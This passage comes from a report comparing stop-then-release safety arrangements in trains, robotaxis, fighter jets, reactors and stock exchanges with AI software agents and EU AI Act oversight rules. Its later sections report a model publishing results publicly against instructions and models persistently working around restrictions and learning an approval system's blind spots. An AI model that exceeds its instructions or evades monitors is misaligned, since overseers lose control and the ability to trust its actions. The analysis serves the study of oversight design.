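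Risk analysts also consider training the company's responsibility. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) models a generic robotaxi fleet and identifies 20 hazard scenarios. Its measures for reducing these risks include training remote supervisors, giving them suitable working conditions and keeping the vehicles connected. The assessment is qualitative, so it can't show how many accidents better training would prevent.

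### Standards for remote staff

Three recent documents deal with remote staff. BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (Flex 1887) is a British guide, now in its second version. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* appeared on 25 August 2026 and comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. ISO's technical specification *Road Vehicles* (TS 17691) was still a committee draft in June 2026.

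| Document | Who it covers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BSI Flex 1887 | Remote operators who monitor, assist or take over driving, mainly in trials and early services | Selection, training, competence, workstations and risk management |
| SAE International (AVSC) | Remote assistants for driverless vehicles | Training, qualification, assessment and performance |
| ISO draft TS 17691 | Remote monitors and assistants for low-speed automated driving | Human abilities and limits, handing over work, perception and passengers |

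The British and AVSC guidance comes closest to the principle of regular practice. The ISO draft excludes driver training, licensing and fitness, but its model of human limits is directly relevant to how much time and information people need. The draft covers only low speeds, so it excludes many of the hardest handovers, including those on motorways. It also does not cover remote drivers.

None of the three is mainly about the vehicle's own fallback. BSI leaves the technical parameters of remote operation to a companion guide, Flex 1886, so a company could train its staff well under Flex 1887 and still give them a car that waits in the road whenever they are busy. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, an earlier AVSC guide, is more relevant to showing the cause of a stop. It gives examples of situations that may prompt a request and of data that assistants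 might use.

The standards record professional judgement and are not fully independent of the research. Birrell, Bogg and Vincent helped write the first version of Flex 1887, according to Coventry University (2024). Birrell and Bogg also ran the supervision experiment, so any agreement between the guide and their findings would not be independent confirmation. AVSC members must agree unanimously before they publish a best practice, according to SAE Update (2024). This makes companies more likely to follow the guidance, but it also lets any member block a requirement it finds too expensive.

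### Meaningful human control

Even when a company follows all these principles, it may still be unclear whether the person really had control. Philosophers and engineers call such control "meaningful human control", a term that became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons. It requires "tracking", which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, such as a cyclist's need for space or a passenger's wish to arrive on time. It also requires "tracing", which means that responsibility for an outcome can be meaningfully traced back to one or more people.

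Neither condition requires someone to hold the controls. A metro train that brakes automatically for a person on the track responds to what its designers, its passengers and that person all want. But a controller who presses a release button without useful information has little meaningful control, despite having formal authority.

In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) tries to turn meaningful human control into something engineers can build and test. Interviews with experts showed that the reasons relevant to a manoeuvre depend on the context, and that several often apply at once. Suryana then developed a supervisory layer that evaluates a car's possible paths against these reasons, and used overtaking a cyclist as an example. The layer works alongside existing planning and control software rather than replacing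 it.

The dissertation also examines whether meaningful human control can be measured. In simulator experiments, behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking during particular interactions but could not establish tracing. This supports the earlier doubt about release records. A log can record that an operator watched a video for 20 seconds and then pressed a button, but not what they understood or whether they felt responsible. An investigator would also have to question the operator and examine the training and information they had received.

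A more debatable proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that an operator will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This would be exhausting over a whole shift, and the vigilance research suggests that people are unlikely to sustain it. When a vehicle has stopped, the operator needs that sense of danger only while deciding whether to release it. But Suryana studied manoeuvre planning and partly automated driving, so the dissertation doesn't test remote releases.

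### Releasing one stopped shuttle

Suppose a driverless shuttle with three passengers is travelling at 20 km/h along a quiet street when something bumps against its front left corner. The shuttle brakes, switches on its hazard lights and requests help from an operator. If the operator doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the request goes to a colleague. The shuttle stays where it is in the meantime, because stopping on this street carries little risk.

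An operator accepts the request, and her screen shows that only she can release the shuttle. It also lists a contact at the front left with an unknown cause. In the video from before the bump, a cardboard box slides towards the wheel and disappears from view. The live video shows a clear road, but no camera covers the space under the shuttle.

The box is the likely cause, but the operator can't confirm it from her desk. She keeps the shuttle stopped, tells the passengers why they are waiting and sends a member of staff. During the wait, her colleagues answer help requests from two other shuttles. After nine minutes, the staff member finds the box jammed against the wheel, removes it, checks under the shuttle and moves clear.

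The operator then gives a release that expires after ten seconds, because the street may have changed by then. A cyclist is passing, and the shuttle's obstacle detection, still active, keeps it stationary until the release expires, so the operator looks again before giving another one. The shuttle covers the first 20 metres at walking pace.

The shuttle waited nine minutes because of a cardboard box, which delayed the passengers and blocked part of the street. The company can get some benefit from the incident by using the video to train operators in its simulator. The trainers should sometimes put something other than a box under the simulated shuttle so that operators don't learn to expect one.

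## Which other autonomous systems can use the same order of action?

An automatic system can act first and leave the next decision to a person if four conditions hold. The system must be able to reach a known safe state in time. The trigger must not depend on the part that may have failed. The system must stay safe while stopped as a person decides what to do, and that person must be able to judge what happened. Nuclear protection systems come closest to the railway's arrangement. Fighter aircraft can't stop in the air, stock exchanges mostly reopen after a set time, and AI software agents often fail to meet several of these conditions.

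### Why these four conditions?

This order of action can fail when one of the conditions it depends on is missing, as examples from trains and cars show. A burning train that stops in a tunnel isn't in a safe state. In Yokohama, the overrun protection relied on the train's direction setting, which no longer matched the way the train was moving. Traffic may hit a car stopped in a live motorway lane while an operator is still looking at the camera images. In Tokyo, the controllers had time to think but no picture of the derailed train.

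Protection is much more reliable when its trigger is independent of the part that drives the vehicle. Suppose the driving part fails dangerously on one journey in 1,000, and the protection fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both occur on about one journey in a million. If one driving failure in ten also disables the protection, both occur on about one journey in 10,000, 100 times as often.

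The table applies the conditions to a metro train and four other systems.

| System | Safe state | Trigger | How long the stop stays safe | Who judges what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | Standing with brakes applied | ATP, separate from the automatic driving | Usually for as long as necessary | A controller, with cameras or staff on site |
| Fighter aircraft | None, only a climb away from the ground | Independent of the pilot, but not of the map and navigation | Seconds | A pilot, who may be unconscious |
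| Nuclear reactor | Shut down and cooled | Separate protection system | As long as cooling continues | Operators, after about 30 minutes |
| Stock exchange | Trading halted | A fixed fall in prices | Minutes to hours | Thousands of traders |
| AI software agent | Depends on the task | Often another AI model | Depends on what the agent has already started | A user or reviewer, who may face too many actions |

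### Fighter aircraft recover and hand back

The F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that acts when a pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes how the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. The pilot then gets control back without anyone having to authorize it.

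The system's three priorities are, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Skoog, who managed the NASA project that tested the system, sets them out in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009). Doing no harm means that the system acts only if the manoeuvre is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse. The system also monitors its own data for errors, which is important because it relies on a map, as the Cruise robotaxi does.

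Preventing collisions is the last priority in automatic ground collision avoidance for aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project explains that pilots switch off automation that constantly interferes with their flying, which removes its protection. An unnecessary pull-up could also distract or disorient a pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above the recovery. A train can brake on weak evidence because a needless stop usually does little harm, but many needless climbs would disrupt a fighter's low-level mission.

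Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment when a recovery will still work, whereas Uber's delay in Tempe began when it was already too late to avoid the collision.

Engineers measured the remaining margin as "available reaction time", which is how much later the recovery could begin and still succeed. The test plan for smooth terrain started with at least 4 seconds and reduced this in stages to no less than 1.5 seconds. An aircraft descending at 150 metres per second loses 225 metres in 1.5 seconds.

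The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, and its undated page gives no count of needless or harmful activations, but each rescue is fairly direct evidence because the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

SpaceDaily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* describes a rescue in which the pilot was unconscious and so couldn't judge what had happened or take back control. The protection has to stay on after such a recovery so that it can pull the aircraft up again if it starts another dive. The design also allows the opposite order of action, in which a pilot who is awake but disoriented asks for a recovery and the autopilot carries it out.

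### Nuclear reactors leave operators half an hour

A reactor's protection system can stop the nuclear chain reaction within seconds, usually by dropping control rods into the core. But the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6 per cent of full power at first and about 1.5 per cent after an hour. In a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, that is still 45 megawatts. The safe state therefore includes cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then cut the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

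Designers have to give the automatic systems enough capacity to cope alone at first. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator to its inspectors, says nobody should need to act for about 30 minutes after these systems start. European reference levels for reactors use the same figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

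The half hour is 180 times as long as the ten seconds that a Level 3 car must allow before it starts to stop. It is a design rule, not a measurement of how long operators take. The rule is based on the assumption that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and have many alarms to interpret.

If operators do have to act later, the company must show that they can finish in time. Let *p* be the minutes they need to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, and *e* the minutes they need to carry it out. If the safety system must be running within *L* minutes of the first indication, the requirement is

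max(30, *p*) + *e* < *L*

The company can't count on the operators to begin the action before 30 minutes have passed. If diagnosis takes 20 minutes and the action takes 10, the company may therefore assume that they finish after 40 minutes. If diagnosis takes 45 minutes, they finish after 55. A system that must be running within 50 minutes would pass only in the first case.

During the half hour, operators may start a protective action early or repair one that has failed, but the design must not let them cancel or weaken a correct action while its protection signal is still active. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misjudged how much water the reactor held, so they cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

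ONR accepts shorter times where the task is simple. A crane driver is already in control, sees faults clearly and can always make the crane safe by stopping it. A train driver who sees a red signal is in much the same position. A remote operator looking at a stranded robotaxi is more like a reactor operator, because the car may have stopped for many reasons and the best response varies.

Unlike a train with its brakes applied, a reactor also needs a second stage after shutdown, which people carry out. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British reactor design describes procedures for restoring the plant to a safe and stable state, including the change from hot to cold shutdown.

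### Stock exchanges reopen by the clock

US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 per cent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 7.12 and matching rules at other exchanges set these thresholds. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

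Trading in a single share generally pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds. The exchange that lists the share then reopens trading with an auction, in which it collects orders and looks for a price at which as many as possible can trade. The exchange can extend the pause if buy and sell orders are still too far apart.

Trading can resume after a halt even if nobody has found out why prices fell. Restarting a robotaxi without knowing why it stopped would be reckless if a person were underneath, but a falling market may have no single cause that anyone could remove. The halt gives thousands of traders time to check the news and withdraw orders they no longer want. They know how long it will last, so they can also plan for the reopening.

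Traders who know about a fixed threshold can react before the market reaches it, a weakness that a braking curve doesn't share. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Anyone afraid of being unable to sell had a reason to sell before the market had fallen 7 per cent. The rule ended trading early twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. The regulator then suspended it. Shares were already under pressure for other reasons, so the rule may have sped up the fall without causing it.

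Trades completed before a halt normally stand, so a halt can prevent further losses but doesn't reverse earlier ones.

### Software agents can stop halfway through a job

An AI software agent is a program in which an AI model uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Ending the program may take a fraction of a second, but the difficulty is the state in which this leaves whatever the agent was working on.

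Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each old record once it has made the copy. If someone halts it after 6,000, each database will hold only part of the list, and staff who rely on either one will miss customers. Letting the agent finish might be safer than leaving the records split, whereas letting a train continue after it has braked for an obstacle is rarely safer than keeping it stopped.

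Programmers can prevent this within one database with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. They can also have the agent copy all the records first and delete the originals only after a person has checked the copies. Neither method can undo a sent email or a payment that another company has already received.

#### Effects that have already spread

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on one task for a very long time. In one case, the model published its results on a public site, although OpenAI had told it to post them only internally. The company quickly withdrew the results, but other people had already seen them and used them in their own work. This seems to have done little harm, but a confidential file could have spread in the same way.

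Pausing the model may not stop everything it started. A program it launched on another computer can keep running, and a message it scheduled can still go out. A useful stop would therefore also end those programs and withdraw the agent's access to accounts.

#### Too many actions to review

If an agent takes one action every five seconds, 100 agents take 72,000 an hour. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each action can check 180 an hour, so reviewing everything would take 400 people. If only one action in 100 required approval, four people would be enough, but software would have to pick the right actions for them to review.

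Reviewing actions one at a time would also miss some problems. OpenAI found that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A robotaxi's remote assistant usually has to understand only one scene, but someone reviewing an agent may have to read through hours of work to see what its actions are leading to.

#### How OpenAI paused and restored its model

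After incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to follow its instructions over longer periods, and added a monitor that examines each session as a whole. It then restored limited access.

The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. A driverless railway follows the same order. But the user deciding whether to resume is also waiting for the result, and may not know much about the systems the agent has accessed. Railway controllers also feel pressure from the timetable, but they usually have rules on what to check.

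Frequent false alarms would make careless releases more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 1,000 goes wrong, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of these but also pauses 1 per cent of harmless sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, it would pause 9 that had gone wrong and about 100 that hadn't. Users would soon learn that "continue" is nearly always the right answer. OpenAI says its first safeguards were deliberately conservative and that it has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

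OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own work and gave no detection rate. Replaying known failures also can't show how well the monitor would catch new kinds of failure.

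### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system's maker must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
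- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The last requirement goes further than an off switch. For the agent moving customer records, a button that stopped it with the list split between two databases would arguably not be enough. But the article doesn't define a safe state. It also gives a person the power to stop the system, but doesn't require the system to stop by itself first or to wait for a release afterwards.

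Article 14 comes closest to a release in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A software agent that selects job applicants could be high-risk. Being able to use tools isn't enough to make an agent high-risk, so one that tidies up a programmer's files probably wouldn't be.

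#### Cars and trains

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or main-line trains. They belong to a group of products that already have their own EU safety laws, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that only a few provisions of the Act, not including Article 14, apply to AI systems in this group.

The EU AI Act can still influence the rules for these vehicles. The European Commission's *Article 106* requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components for railways. *Article 107* contains the same clause for motor vehicles. The railway clause took effect on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 106*.

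Taking a requirement into account leaves more freedom than applying it. The European Union says in the 2026 regulation that the separate laws will include corresponding requirements "in due course", but sets no deadline. It moved machinery into the same group and did set a deadline there. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

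Many of the trains in this report may not be affected by the Act, even indirectly. The railway directive that Article 106 amends doesn't cover metros, where most unattended trains run, and an ATP system that calculates a braking curve by fixed rules probably doesn't count as AI under the Act. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as Auto GCAS.

### Is transport a poor model for general AI?

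Critics of the comparison can point out that a train faces fairly few dangers, and that braking is the right response to most of them. A general AI system may do work as varied as writing software and negotiating contracts, and no single action makes all of its possible tasks safe. It can also run as many copies at once, so stopping one may leave the others running.

A more serious difference is that nothing in a train searches for a way around ATP. OpenAI found that its model often kept trying when it met a restriction, and that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots. The trigger may then fail because the model it is supposed to stop has learned how to avoid it.

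Defenders of the comparison can reply that standing still was not always safe for trains either. Engineers and lawmakers had to create the safe state that driverless trains now rely on. Many early railways separated trains only by time, so a train that broke down could be hit by the next one. At Armagh in Ireland in 1889, a crowded train stalled on a hill and the crew divided it. The rear carriages rolled back into the next train, killing about 80 people. Parliament then gave the government power to require signalling that kept trains a safe distance apart, and brakes that came on automatically if a train split.

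Designers can do something similar for software agents by having an agent work on a copy of the data, holding its outgoing messages until someone approves them, and giving it access only to the accounts it needs. They would not give an agent a task that has no acceptable way to stop, just as Kröger and Brettin would keep automated cars out of tunnels where they can't stop acceptably. These limits make an agent slower and less useful, but they could make the railway's order of action workable for many well-defined tasks.

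The reply is less convincing for a model that works around its limits. Railways have some experience of this problem, because people bypass protection too, as happened with the open door in Sydney. A lock that physically secures the door is harder to defeat than a procedure, and an agent on a computer with no outside connection has fewer ways out than one that has only been told to stay inside. But a model can keep trying for hours, whereas a member of staff might give up on a stuck door after a few tries. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met such a restriction, so a barrier that held against them may not hold against a more persistent successor.
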